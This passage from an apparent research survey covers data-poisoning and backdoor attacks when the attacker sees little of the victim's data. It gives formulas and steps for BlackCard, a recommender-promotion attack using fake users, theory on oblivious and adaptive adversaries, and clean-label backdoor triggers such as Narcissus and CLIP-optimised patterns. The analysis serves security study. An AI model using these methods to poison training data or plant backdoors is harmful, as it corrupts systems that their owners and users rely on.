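Jagielski and colleagues proved that a defence using only the data can't stop every attack if the model chooses a label separately for each group. If $n$ clean examples fall into $k$ groups, at least one group has $n/k$ examples or fewer. An attacker can add an equal number with the opposite label, and the defence then can't determine which label is correct. The proof assumes that groups do not overlap. Real models were more robust, and no group fell to 0% accuracy even at $\alpha=2$. A defender with a carefully checked set of examples from the attacked group could also detect the attack.

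Label flipping uses the surrogate mainly for the clusters. The researchers also tried optimising the pixels, on ten UTKFace groups at $\alpha=1$. When the victim trained only its last layer, a fast method raised the average damage from 8.4 to 15.5 points, and a much slower one to 38.6. When the victim trained all its layers, the fast method reduced the damage from 23.5 to 18.2 points.

### A borrowed model instead of a sample

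*Practical Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Guo and Liu, 2020) presents BlackCard, a targeted clean-label attack that uses none of the victim's training data. The attacker needs to know the victim's task and class names, and needs either a model already trained for a similar task or enough relevant data to train one.

The attacker first makes a copy of this model and trains the copy to give the target $t$ the label of a base image $b$. It then searches for a poisoned image $x$ that minimises

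$$\lVert x-b\rVert^2+\alpha\left(\lVert f(x)-1\rVert^2-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(b)\rVert^2+\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the probability that the altered copy assigns to the base label, $\phi$ is the feature extractor of the original model, and $\alpha$ balances the terms. The first and last terms are those of feature collision. The other two terms make the altered copy confident in the base label and push the poison's features away from those of the base image. Guo and Liu's reasoning is that the victim will then have to connect the label with the target's features.

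In the main experiments, the target was a plain black card, and the attacker tried to make the model classify it as each of the existing classes. A single poisoned image succeeded in at least 98% of attempts on five of six tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces. On the sixth, CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 10.4% of attempts. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a model that was unaffected by the poison and always gave the card the same label would match the attacker's choice about 10% of the time. One image therefore probably had no effect there. With several poisoned images, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts on all six tasks.

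The attack depends on the borrowed model being no more accurate than the victim's. On handwritten digits, when the victim's accuracy was 83% and the borrowed model's was 98%, the victim gave the attacker's label a probability of only 8%. When the accuracies were reversed, the probability was nearly 100%. Guo and Liu suggest that the attacker choose a mediocre model, since victims will usually use the best one available.

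BlackCard's attacker never handles the victim's training images, but its surrogate may already reflect them. The borrowed models listed for CIFAR-10 were built by others for that dataset, so they probably learned from the same public images as the victims. The experiments do not include a borrowed model whose training data is known to be separate.

### Recommendations that any user can see

A recommender system shows users products, films or songs they may like. Many use collaborative filtering, which infers these preferences from what other users viewed, bought or rated. *Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) studied an attacker who sees neither this history nor the algorithm, but can read the site's recommendations. The system is already running and keeps learning from new activity, so the attacker can observe a trained version of the model they want to poison.

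The attacker follows links from one item to similar ones, or opens accounts, rates items and records the recommendations. It then trains a surrogate that places every item in a vector space. If the site recommends item $j$ alongside item $i$ but does not recommend item $k$, part of the training loss is

$$\max\left(0,\;m+d_{ij}^2-d_{ik}^2\right)$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, and $m$ is a safety margin. The loss falls as recommended items move closer together than unrelated ones. Further terms account for the angles between vectors and for rankings and ratings where the site shows them. The attacker works out on the surrogate which relations between items to change, and imitates those relations with fake users.

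On data from real websites, the researchers measured what share of the surrogate's ten closest items were among the site's own recommendations. The share was 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, where they had collected a quarter of the listings, 81% for Airbnb listings across the United States, where they had collected 7.6%, and 74% for Amazon, where they had collected about 0.014% of the products. The test items came from the collected data, so these figures are weak evidence about products the attacker had not seen.

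For ethical reasons, the researchers ran the attacks only on local copies of recommender systems, using existing datasets. They compared their promotion attack with two others that used knowledge of the algorithm and the full history. They measured the average share of users' top ten recommendations filled by the promoted items. Across three algorithms and two datasets, their attack achieved 46% to 85% of the better rival's result when fake users equalled 1% of the real ones, and 75% to 94% when they equalled 5%. With one of the algorithms on a small film dataset, for example, promoted items filled 25.4% of the places with 5% fake users, compared with 31.2% for the rival. The rivals also used different methods, so the gap is not due only to missing data.

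The attack still assumes that the site uses collaborative filtering, displays its recommendations openly and counts the activity of fake accounts. For the smallest dataset, the attacker's observations covered almost every item.

### A statistic, a region or a single point

The same sampling arithmetic helps explain why these attackers' results differed so much. An average over 120,000 files barely changes from one sample to another, but the number of clean examples in a cluster changes more. If a CIFAR-10 cluster has about 181 examples in one sample of 25,000, the count in another will typically differ by about 19, or 10%. For a UTKFace cluster of 38, the typical difference is about 9, or 23%. An attacker who needs as many poisoned examples as clean ones can allow for this by adding some extra poison.

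The success of a targeted attack may depend on one or two clean examples close to the target. If training sets contain, on average, one example close enough to protect the target, about 37% will have none and 26% will have two or more, and an attacker with a disjoint sample can't tell which kind the victim has. This fits the results for StingRay, whose success rate on Android malware fell by almost half when the attacker held only a tenth of the victim's apps. But the attacks also used different amounts of poison. Severi and colleagues added 6,000 files, StingRay added at most 425, and the attacks on deep image networks usually added five images. More poison can make up for a poor estimate, and no experiment compares a statistic, a region and a single target using equal amounts of data and poison.

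Jagielski and colleagues compared ways of choosing targets for a fixed attack. They used Witches' Brew, an existing targeted attack, against sets of 30 CIFAR-10 images, with 500 poisoned images per attack. It succeeded on 13.4% of the target images when each set came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they drew each set at random from one class. An attacker who can choose which images to target therefore gains from choosing similar ones.

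BlackCard had a single target and no sample, yet it succeeded almost every time. Its main target, a plain black card, probably made this easier. The card resembles nothing in the training sets, so there are unlikely to be correctly labelled examples nearby to counteract the poison. If there are none, the attacker does not need to learn where the clean examples are. Guo and Liu also show successful attacks on other targets, including a speed limit sign, but report no success rate for ordinary images from the victim's own classes.

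## 2021 to 2024: what theory says about not seeing the sample

An attacker whose sample is disjoint from the victim's knows neither the exact distribution nor which examples the victim drew from it. Experiments with substitute data usually measure the combined effect of these two gaps. Theorists have isolated the effect of not seeing the victim's sample by studying an attacker who has not seen it but knows the distribution exactly and has unlimited computing power.

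### Two adversaries

Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, work they first posted in 2024, call this attacker sample-oblivious. It has to choose its corruption before the victim draws any data. A sample-adaptive adversary sees every drawn example and then chooses. Both know the distribution and the victim's algorithm, and both can corrupt a share $\eta$ of the data. What they can do to that share depends on the type of corruption:

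| Corruption | Sample-adaptive adversary | Sample-oblivious adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Inspects the clean examples, then adds its own | Mixes a distribution of its choice into the clean one |
| Removing | Deletes chosen examples from the sample | Cuts a region with probability $\eta$ out of the distribution |
| Replacing | Swaps chosen examples for others | Changes the distribution so that no event's probability moves by more than $\eta$ |
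| Relabelling | Changes the labels of chosen examples | Changes the labelling rule on a share $\eta$ of inputs |

Someone who contributes data to another party's training set can usually only add examples, so the first row is closest to ordinary poisoning.

### An average of 1,000 numbers

Suppose the victim averages 1,000 independent draws from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker adds ten points, each between −10 and 10. Setting all ten to 10 adds 100 to the sum and raises the average of the 1,010 numbers by about 0.099. Random variation in the clean draws gives that average a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000}/1010$, or about 0.031.

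An attacker who wants the highest possible average gains nothing from seeing the draws, because ten points at 10 are the best choice whatever the draws are. Seeing them does help an attacker who wants the average to land within 0.001 of 0.05. If the draws sum to $S$, this attacker can pick ten points that add up to $1010\times0.05-S$. This works unless $S$ is below about −50, so it succeeds about 94% of the time. An attacker who hasn't seen the draws can only make the expected average 0.05, and succeeds about 2.5% of the time.

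### Learners for which the sample matters

Some learners' outputs depend on exact values. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022, work from 2021) gives an extreme example. The victim receives a large number of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An attacker who has seen the flips can force either answer by changing a few of them, but one who hasn't seen them can barely change the probability of a "yes".

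*A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) describes a more natural case. The victim uses LASSO to select the features that affect an outcome, and the attacker wants LASSO to select one that doesn't. For example, a drug company might want an irrelevant gene to look like a cause of a disease. When there are many features and few examples, some irrelevant feature will probably come so close to being selected by chance that a few poisoned examples are enough to get it selected. The researchers call such a feature unstable.

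An attacker who has seen the sample can look for an unstable feature, but knowing only the distribution doesn't help, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be unstable. Suppose each of 500,000 irrelevant features has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being unstable. At least one will be unstable in more than 99% of samples, but a random guess will find one only about once in 100,000 attempts. The attacker can't target all the features at once either, because the set-up limits the size of each poisoned example.

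Deng and colleagues proved that this gap can be arbitrarily wide. For any number of poisoned examples and any two probabilities, one low and one high, there is a LASSO problem where every oblivious attacker succeeds with at most the low probability, while an attacker who sees the sample can succeed with at least the high one.

They also ran experiments with 300 artificial examples and 500,000 features. The attacker saw a random share of the examples, from none to all, and targeted the feature that looked most unstable. With no examples, it chose a feature at random and needed far more poison on average than an attacker who saw them all. The results were similar on two sets of gene data with fewer than 200 patients each, where the attacker could not identify the most unstable feature even with half of the data. On MNIST digits, the attacker needed less poison as soon as it saw a modest share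 of the data, which the researchers attributed to the lower noise.

Choosing at random does not disadvantage the attacker on the artificial data, because all irrelevant features there are alike. Real genes differ, so an attacker with data on other patients might have chosen better than at random. The gene results may therefore exaggerate how much seeing the victim's sample helps the attacker.

Xiao and colleagues' attack on LASSO, by contrast, worked about as well with substitute data. It aimed only to raise the overall error of models with 114 features, whereas Deng and colleagues' attacker needs to find one accidental weakness among a huge number of features. The attacker's aim and the shape of the data can therefore affect how much it matters what data the attacker has seen, even when the learner is the same.

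### Algorithms that use only averages

Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked when the two adversaries are equally strong. Their first theorem is about statistical query algorithms, which receive only averages over the data, such as the share of emails that contain a certain word, and never individual examples. These algorithms must work with any answer within a set tolerance of the true average.

Against these algorithms, a sample-adaptive adversary is essentially no more powerful than a sample-oblivious one if the sample is large enough. This holds for all the corruption types in the table, without any change to the victim's algorithm. In a large sample, the random variation in the averages is smaller than the tolerance, so an attacker gains nothing by knowing it. The theorem doesn't cover the coin-counting learner because that learner depends on an exact count.

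### Subsampling against added examples

The second theorem covers every algorithm, but only when the adversary adds examples. It also requires the victim to add a step called a subsampling filter. If the algorithm needs $n$ examples, the victim collects a larger number $M$, including the poison, and runs the algorithm on $n$ of them chosen at random.

Blanc and Valiant outline the proof for the case where half of the data is poison:

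1. Fix one set of poison before the victim draws the clean data. The probability that this set does noticeably better than the best oblivious attack shrinks exponentially as $M$ grows.
2. A sample-adaptive adversary can choose among all possible sets after seeing the clean data. The number of sets also grows exponentially with $M$, so one of them might still do much better.
3. A subsample of $n$ examples contains only a small part of a large poison set. The adversary would do almost as well with about $n^2/\varepsilon$ distinct points, each copied many times, because the subsample rarely contains two copies of the same point. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error the victim will accept.
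4. If $|X|$ is the number of possible examples, there are at most $|X|^{n^2/\varepsilon}$ such sets, however large $M$ is. For a large enough $M$, it is therefore unlikely that any of them does much better than the best oblivious attack.

Blanc, Lange and colleagues point out that the LASSO method in Deng and colleagues' example would withstand the sample-adaptive attacker if it subsampled first.

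In the averaging example, subsampling stops an attacker from setting the victim's average precisely, but not from shifting it. Suppose the victim averages a random 100 of the 1,010 numbers. If the attacker has set the full average to exactly 0.05, the victim's average varies by about 0.1 around that value and lands within 0.001 of it less than 1% of the time. But ten points at 10 still raise the average by 0.099, because the subsample contains, on average, the same share of poison. Subsampling also makes the average less accurate even without poison, since an average of 100 draws has about three times the spread of an average of 1,000.

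### The general theorem

The argument for added examples fails when the adversary can remove examples. An attacker can't usefully choose which positions to delete without knowing which examples are in them, so the number of plans can't be reduced in the same way. Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that subsampling works anyway, and Blanc and Valiant proved it for all the corruption types above.

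In their theorem, the victim collects

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{n^4(\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

examples and runs the original algorithm on a random $n$ of them. The degree $d$ is the number of things the adversary can turn one example into, including the example itself. It is 2 if the adversary can only remove examples or flip a yes-or-no label. If it can replace an example with anything, $d$ is the number of possible examples. For any outcome the attacker might want, the highest probability that a sample-adaptive adversary can achieve against the subsampling victim differs by at most $\varepsilon$ from what a sample-oblivious one can achieve against the original algorithm.

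The number of examples grows polynomially, which theorists count as efficient, but it is still very large. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 examples, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=2$, the formula gives about $5\times10^{15}$ examples, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

### How the proof works

It is easy to show that the sample-adaptive adversary is at least as strong, because it can carry out an oblivious plan and make small adjustments to stay within its budget. The hard part is to show that subsampling removes any further advantage:

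1. The obvious approach is to find one oblivious plan that produces the same subsamples as the adaptive attack. Blanc and Valiant show that this can fail. Let the clean data be fair coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, and let the adversary change half of them. After seeing the flips, it changes whichever value is rarer, so the sample becomes all 0s or all 1s with equal probability. Two randomly chosen flips then always match. Under an oblivious plan the flips are independent, so if 0 and 1 are equally likely, two flips match only half the time.
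2. An oblivious adversary can reproduce this attack if it tosses a coin in advance and then commits to all 0s or all 1s. The random choice between plans gives it no extra power, because at least one of the plans must do as well as their average. It is therefore enough to imitate every adaptive attack with a random mixture of oblivious plans.
3. To find the mixture, the proof divides the adaptive attack into cases. It reveals $k$ randomly chosen points of the corrupted sample and treats each combination of values as a separate case. In the coin example, one revealed flip shows whether the sample is all 0s or all 1s.
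4. Within a case, the $n$ points of a subsample must be nearly independent, as they would be under an oblivious plan. If the remaining points still depend on each other, revealing more of them uses up some of that dependence, and the total amount is limited. The average error from this source is at most
$$n\sqrt{\frac{\ln d}{2k}}+\frac{2nk}{m}.$$
5. Each case must also be something that an oblivious adversary could afford. If the proof revealed the whole sample, each case would be a fixed list of examples, and an adversary with a limited budget could not usually turn a broad distribution into such a list. If $k$ is small compared with $m$, the revealed points say little about the rest of the clean data. The main part of this error is about $n\sqrt{k\ln d/(2m)}$.
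6. The first error requires $k$ to be around $n^2\ln d/\varepsilon^2$. The second then requires $m$ to be around $n^2k\ln d/\varepsilon^2$, which gives the formula in the theorem.

### How much extra data is unavoidable

No general method can avoid a polynomial increase in the number of examples needed. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating how many equally likely values a distribution can produce. A learner can count repeats, since a smaller set of values produces them sooner. An adversary who sees the sample and can delete half of it removes every repeat. If the learner needs $n$ examples against an oblivious adversary, it needs roughly $n^2$ against this one. The best possible general bound therefore lies between $n^2$ and $n^4$, apart from logarithmic factors.

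An adaptive adversary, which sees the clean sample, can force a learner to use more examples than an oblivious one can, even when both can only add examples. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, studied a learner that has to decide whether normally distributed data in $p$ dimensions has a mean of zero or a mean at least $\alpha$ away from zero. When $p$ is very large and the poisoning rate is $\eta$, the learner needs about $p\eta^3/\alpha^4$ examples against the oblivious adversary and $p\eta^2/\alpha^4$ against the adaptive one. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the learner needs about a hundred times as many examples against the adaptive adversary, ignoring constants and logarithms.

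The clean examples add up to a vector that points in a random direction. In many dimensions, poison chosen in advance is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to that vector, while an attacker who has seen the data can point the poison along it or against it. Seeing the data gives the attacker no advantage if the learner has to estimate the mean instead of testing it. The advantage also seems to disappear for testing if the learner has to run in a reasonable time, because efficient algorithms appear to need as many examples against an attacker who hasn't seen the data as against one who has.

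Later work has reduced one of the general theorem's data requirements and shown that another is unavoidable. In the theorem, reducing the permitted error $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the required data by 10,000. A learner can normally reduce its risk of failure with less additional data, by training several models on separate parts of the data and testing them on another part. This method can fail when an adversary has seen all the parts, because it can coordinate its poison across them. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, found a different procedure for classification learners. Its data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

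The dependence on the number of possible examples can't be removed. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows this using a family of distributions from a 2023 paper by Ben-David and colleagues. The distributions cover infinitely many possible values, and each distribution occasionally produces a marker that identifies it. A learner can work out the right distribution when the adversary adds examples without seeing the sample. An adversary who sees the sample can add what a different distribution would have produced, and the learner then can't tell the two distributions apart, however much data it has. Lechner and colleagues describe the problem as somewhat contrived. Images and texts stored on a computer have a finite number of possible values, so the general theorem still applies to them.

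Blanc, Huang and colleagues also show how an attacker who sees the sample can get the effect of removing examples by adding others. Some learners ignore contradictory pairs, in which the same input has two labels. An attacker who knows a clean example can cancel it by adding a copy with the opposite label. Replacing the example therefore takes two poisoned ones, the copy that cancels it and the substitute. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's inputs can't do this reliably.

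### What carries over to poisoning

Blanc and Valiant conclude that keeping a dataset private gives little more robustness than making it public, while Deng et al. and Canonne et al. suggest that secrecy could be a partial defence. These claims are compatible because they concern different victims. Hiding the data may make a victim with a fixed algorithm and a fixed amount of data safer, but a victim who can collect vastly more data can get similar protection by training on only a small subsample of it. The first case is more realistic because companies normally train on most of the data they have.

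Subsampling also protects only against the advantage an attacker gains from knowing the sample. The theorem gives no reason to expect subsampling to stop an attack that works when planned from the distribution alone. This applies to a contributor who submits a fixed batch of files without seeing the others, since Blanc and Valiant proved that such an attacker is equivalent to the oblivious and adaptive attackers who add examples.

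Despite this equivalence, an attacker with substitute data may be less dangerous than one with the victim's data. The oblivious adversary in these theorems knows the exact probability of every possible example and has unlimited time to compute the best attack. A real attacker estimates the distribution from a few thousand files, perhaps from the wrong source, and searches for poison using a surrogate model that may differ from the victim's. None of these theorems bounds how much less effective the attack becomes as a result. When Suciu and colleagues' attack on Android malware detectors weakened with a small disjoint sample, the cause could have been a poor estimate of the distribution as well as the absence of particular clean examples. With more substitute data, an attacker can improve the estimate but still can't learn which examples the victim drew.

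## 2022 to 2026: backdoors built from one class of the data

The sample-oblivious adversary knows the distribution of all the victim's data, but a contributor to a real dataset may know only one class. The contributor to the face classifier, for example, has only their own photos. *Wicked Oddities* (Nguyen, Ngoc-Hieu and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of a plant classifier for which suppliers in different regions each provide images of the species that grow there.

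Such a contributor can still try a clean-label backdoor by adding a trigger to some of their own images and keeping the correct labels. Their class is then the target class, meaning the class they want the trained model to assign to any image with the trigger.

### Why correctly labelled images make weak poison

Zeng and colleagues compared correct and incorrect labels by adding a small patch, the trigger, to 25 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. When they patched images from other classes and relabelled them as birds, the model later labelled 88.12% of images with the patch as birds. The rate was only 2.60% when they patched real bird images, whose labels were already correct.

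The training loss explains much of this gap. The usual loss on a single example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the example's label. Each training step pushes up the score for that label in proportion to $1-p$. If the model already recognises a bird photo with $p=0.99$, the push is 0.01, and the model learns little from the patch on it. A frog photo labelled "bird" might start at $p=0.01$, so the push is 0.99, and the patch is the only feature that fits the label.

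An attacker can compensate by poisoning most of the class. When Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the bird images, three simple clean-label attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. But accuracy on clean bird images fell from 94% to about 85%, while accuracy on every other class stayed above 89%, so a victim who compared the classes would notice the drop.

Earlier researchers found ways to use less poison, but these required data from the other classes:

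- The Label-Consistent attack makes the natural features of the poisoned images harder to learn. The attacker either alters the images until a surrogate misclassifies them or uses a generative model to mix in features of another class.
- The Hidden Trigger attack uses feature collision. The attacker alters target-class images until their feature vectors nearly match those of images from another class that contain the trigger.
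- In the Sleeper Agent attack, the attacker alters target-class images so that training on them changes the model in almost the same way as training on mislabelled images with the trigger. Calculating this change requires a surrogate trained on all the classes.

In all three attacks, the trigger is an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the target class. Zeng and colleagues considered this the main reason such attacks need so much poison.

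### Narcissus: a trigger that strengthens the target class

Their own attack, Narcissus, uses a trigger designed for the target class:

1. The attacker trains a surrogate on public images from other classes and another source.
2. The attacker fine-tunes the surrogate for five rounds on examples of the target class.
3. The attacker searches for one pattern that makes the surrogate more confident in the target label when added to target-class examples.
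4. The attacker adds this pattern to a few of these examples and submits them with their correct labels.
5. Once the victim has trained its model, the attacker adds a stronger version of the pattern to any image that the model should misclassify.

The search in step 3 solves

$$\delta^{\star}=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{(x,t)\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta),\,t\bigr)$$

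where $\delta$ is the trigger, $D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class examples, $t$ is their label, $f_{\text{sur}}$ is the surrogate, and $\mathcal{L}$ is its loss. No pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, which the researchers set at 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Zeng and colleagues describe the resulting pattern as pointing towards the inside of the target class. If the target class is birds, the direction towards its middle depends mainly on the bird images. Pushing a frog image just across the boundary between frogs and birds would require knowing where that boundary lies in the victim's model, which also depends on the frogs in its training data. According to the researchers, this is why the trigger still works when the surrogate's data and architecture differ from those of the victim's model.

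The attacker still needs some images from other classes, because a surrogate trained only on birds could label everything "bird" without learning what birds look like. The public images provide these other classes, which don't have to match the victim's.

The researchers attacked one class in each of three datasets and averaged three runs. The success rates are for test images from all the other classes:

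| Victim's data | Surrogate's public data | Target class | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of small images) | Bird | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 97.36% |
| PubFig (faces of 83 public figures) | CelebA (faces of celebrities) | Miley Cyrus | 3 of 12,454 (0.024%) | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Caltech-256 (photos of objects) | Bullfrog | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 85.81% |

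The victims' overall accuracy on clean images changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues also tried all nine combinations of three surrogate and three victim architectures on CIFAR-10, and the success rate ranged from 82% to 100%. The surrogate with the highest accuracy generally produced the best trigger, whether or not the victim had the same architecture. BlackCard, by contrast, works best with a mediocre surrogate, and Guo and Liu had advised using one.

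### How much data Narcissus really does without

In one test on CIFAR-10, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and trained the surrogate on the public data alone. The success rate was still 85.88%. The attacker used bird images only to optimise the trigger.

This result is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers state that the public and private classes do not overlap, but only the names are distinct, and some of the images show the same kinds of animal. Tiny-ImageNet's bullfrogs, for example, overlap with CIFAR-10's frogs. More importantly, the target class was "bird", and Tiny-ImageNet includes several kinds of bird, such as albatrosses and king penguins, so the surrogate had already learned about birds. The face experiment is a better test in this respect because its public and private photos showed different people.

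The 97.36% figure is also the best of 20 combinations of fine-tuning rounds and optimisation steps. The other 15 combinations with any fine-tuning gave rates between 77% and 96%, and more fine-tuning often made the attack worse. A real attacker can't compare settings on the victim's model, so a rate in this range is more realistic.

The success rates also depend on a stronger trigger at test time. The attacker changed pixels by at most 16 in the training images but magnified the trigger threefold, to at most 48, in the images that the victim had to classify. Zeng and colleagues justify this by arguing that people check training data more carefully than the inputs of a running system. The triggers in competing attacks could change individual pixels by even more. The researchers omitted the magnification when they displayed a small printed-style trigger to a camera using a phone screen, but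 they report only a video demonstration of this and no success rate.

A trigger pattern that resembles the target class might fool even a model that never trained on poisoned data. The paper lists a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the attack needs the poison, but it doesn't specify which trigger this figure refers to.

With 25 poisoned images, none of the rival clean-label attacks exceeded a 6% success rate on CIFAR-10, even though most of them had data from every class. Zeng and colleagues note that earlier studies mostly used poisoning rates of 5% to 20%, at least a hundred times higher. Narcissus evidently needs far less poison, but the comparison doesn't show how well the rivals work at their usual rates.

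A defender can detect the standard version fairly easily. Its trigger contains a lot of fine-grained noise, and a detector that looks for such noise found every poisoned image. Restricting the trigger to smoother patterns lowered the detection rate to 59%. The smoother version succeeded 90.30% of the time but required a poisoning rate of 0.8%, or 400 images instead of 25.

### Ordinary triggers when the attacker's data is limited

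Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, studied what happens to existing backdoors when the attacker is only one of several data sources. They distinguished three limits on the attacker's data:

- Number: the attacker has examples from the same distribution as the victim's data, but only a few.
- Class: the attacker has examples from only some of the classes.
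- Domain: the attacker has examples from a different source, such as ImageNet photos when the model's task is to classify CIFAR-10 images.

The researchers tried three triggers on CIFAR-10. BadNets is a patch of 2 by 2 pixels, and Blended is a second image mixed in at 15% strength. The third is a pattern optimised on a surrogate model trained on the whole training set, which an attacker with limited data could not have. All three triggers, Blended most of all, became less effective as the researchers reduced the number of poisoned examples, the number of classes they came from, or the share of them that came from CIFAR-10 itself.

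The limited-number test doesn't measure the effect of missing data, because the researchers varied how many poisoned examples the attacker submitted, which in effect varied the poisoning rate. The class and domain tests are more informative because the researchers changed where the poisoned examples came from while keeping their number at 1,000 (500 for the optimised trigger in the domain test).

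The variety of the attacker's images mattered more than whether they came from the victim's training data. On CIFAR-10, poison made entirely from ImageNet photos of many classes consistently worked better than mislabelled poison made from a single CIFAR-10 class.

### Entangled features

Li and colleagues attribute the loss of effectiveness to what they call entanglement. The network learns from every feature of a poisoned image, including the ordinary ones, while the attacker wants it to respond only to the trigger.

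Suppose the attacker has only frog images, adds the trigger and labels them "fish". The network may learn to predict "fish" only when an image contains both the trigger and frog features. If the attacker then puts the trigger on a photo of a car, the frog features would be missing and the backdoor would respond weakly. Poisoned images from many classes share only the trigger, so the network is more likely to rely on it alone, which would also explain why variety helps.

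A contributor who has only fish images and labels them correctly is in the worst position to plant a backdoor. The network already learns to associate fish features with the label from the clean fish images, and these features compete with the trigger.

The evidence fits entanglement but is indirect, because none of the experiments measured how much of the network's answer came from the trigger and how much from the rest of the image. With equal amounts of poison, attacks using all classes worked best, followed by those using mislabelled images from one class, then those using correctly labelled images from the target class. BadNets and Blended performed similarly with unrestricted data, but limiting the data weakened Blended more, and Blended's trigger is a natural image that shares more features with ordinary photos. Li and colleagues' heat maps of the image regions that influenced the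 network also differed greatly between images with the same trigger.

### CLIP in place of the missing data

To reduce entanglement, an attacker needs a model that recognises the ordinary features of the victim's classes. Li and colleagues used CLIP, a public OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a frog", so the attacker needs only the names of the victim's classes.

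One of their techniques erases ordinary features from a poisoned image. The attacker adds faint noise $\delta_i$ to image $x_i$ until CLIP considers all $C$ classes equally likely:

$$\delta_i=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\left\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i+\delta)-\left(\tfrac{1}{C},\dots,\tfrac{1}{C}\right)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ gives CLIP's score for each class. The researchers also designed two triggers. For the first, the attacker searches for a pattern that makes CLIP assign the target label to any image the attacker holds. This closely resembles the Narcissus objective, with CLIP as the surrogate. For the second, the attacker searches for a pattern that makes CLIP's representations of different images similar to each other and different from those of their clean versions. This pattern does not depend on the target class.

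On CIFAR-100, with 750 poisoned images from all classes, both CLIP triggers succeeded more than 98% of the time against one victim network, compared with 87.8% for BadNets and 82.5% for Blended. Results were poor when the attacker had only correctly labelled images of the target class, even with 500 poisoned images, as many as a whole CIFAR-100 class contains. Erasing ordinary features at least doubled every trigger's success rate on the same network in this setting, but the rates were low to begin with.

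CLIP is less useful if the victim's images differ from those it trained on. Li and colleagues tested this with satellite photos of 21 kinds of land use, such as harbours and car parks. The victim had only 1,050 training images, the poisoning rate was 5%, and the attacker used mislabelled images from one class:

| Trigger | No erasing | Erasing with CLIP | Erasing with a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite photos |
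|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 69.2% | 66.1% | 83.7% |
| Blended | 32.9% | 33.8% | 52.6% |
| CLIP trigger for the target class | 72.2% | 71.9% | 86.5% |

In the bottom right cell, the fine-tuned model also produced the trigger. Ordinary CLIP gave no clear benefit here, while a model trained on satellite photos improved every attack by at least 14 points. The attacker therefore doesn't need the victim's images, but does need a model already trained on similar ones.

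### Why the two findings are compatible

Zeng and colleagues reported near-perfect success with 25 images of one class, but Li and colleagues found that setting the hardest of all. Both found that ordinary triggers work poorly in it. On CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues measured success rates of 2.60% for BadNets and 1.40% for Blended when the poisoned images kept their correct labels.

The difference lies mostly in the trigger. An arbitrary patch competes with the natural features of the target class, whereas the Narcissus trigger resembles and strengthens them. Li and colleagues mention Narcissus but did not run it, comparing only BadNets, Blended and their own triggers.

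Trigger strength accounts for some of the remaining gap. Li and colleagues limited pixel changes to 8, half the limit in Narcissus, and did not describe magnifying the trigger at test time. When they raised their limit to 16, the success rate with correctly labelled images from one class rose by more than 500%, so it must have been below 17% at the lower limit. They acknowledged that the stronger noise is easier to notice. No experiment compares the two attacks using the same trigger strength, victim and amount of poison.

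### Poisoning the least typical images

A contributor can also improve the attack by choosing which of their images to poison. Nguyen and colleagues reasoned that the trigger should go on the images hardest to learn. If a model gives an unusual bird photo only $p=0.5$, the push on the label's score is 0.5, fifty times the push for a typical photo with $p=0.99$.

Earlier selection methods found hard images by training a surrogate on every class. Nguyen and colleagues offered two alternatives for an attacker with one class. In the first, the attacker runs its images through a public pretrained feature extractor and picks those least similar to the rest of the class. The score of an image $x$ is

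$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{z^{\top}z_i}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z_i\rVert}\right)$$

where $z$ is the feature vector of $x$ and $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the vectors of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the class. The researchers used $k=50$. A high score means that even the nearest neighbours look different.

In the second method, the attacker trains a surrogate to distinguish the target class from unrelated images, then poisons the target-class images with the highest loss. The table shows success rates against one victim architecture when the attacker poisoned 5% of the target class, or 250 images on CIFAR-10 and 75 on GTSRB (39,209 traffic sign images in 43 classes). The unrelated images came from Tiny-ImageNet and formed a single class in the surrogate's training. SIG is a faint wave pattern that, like the trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026), requires no surrogate.

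| Victim's data | Trigger | Random choice | Pretrained model | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 30.81% | 86.24% | 82.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 28.94% | 44.64% | 42.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 50.28% | 76.35% | 72.93% |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 5.72% | 10.37% | 6.22% |
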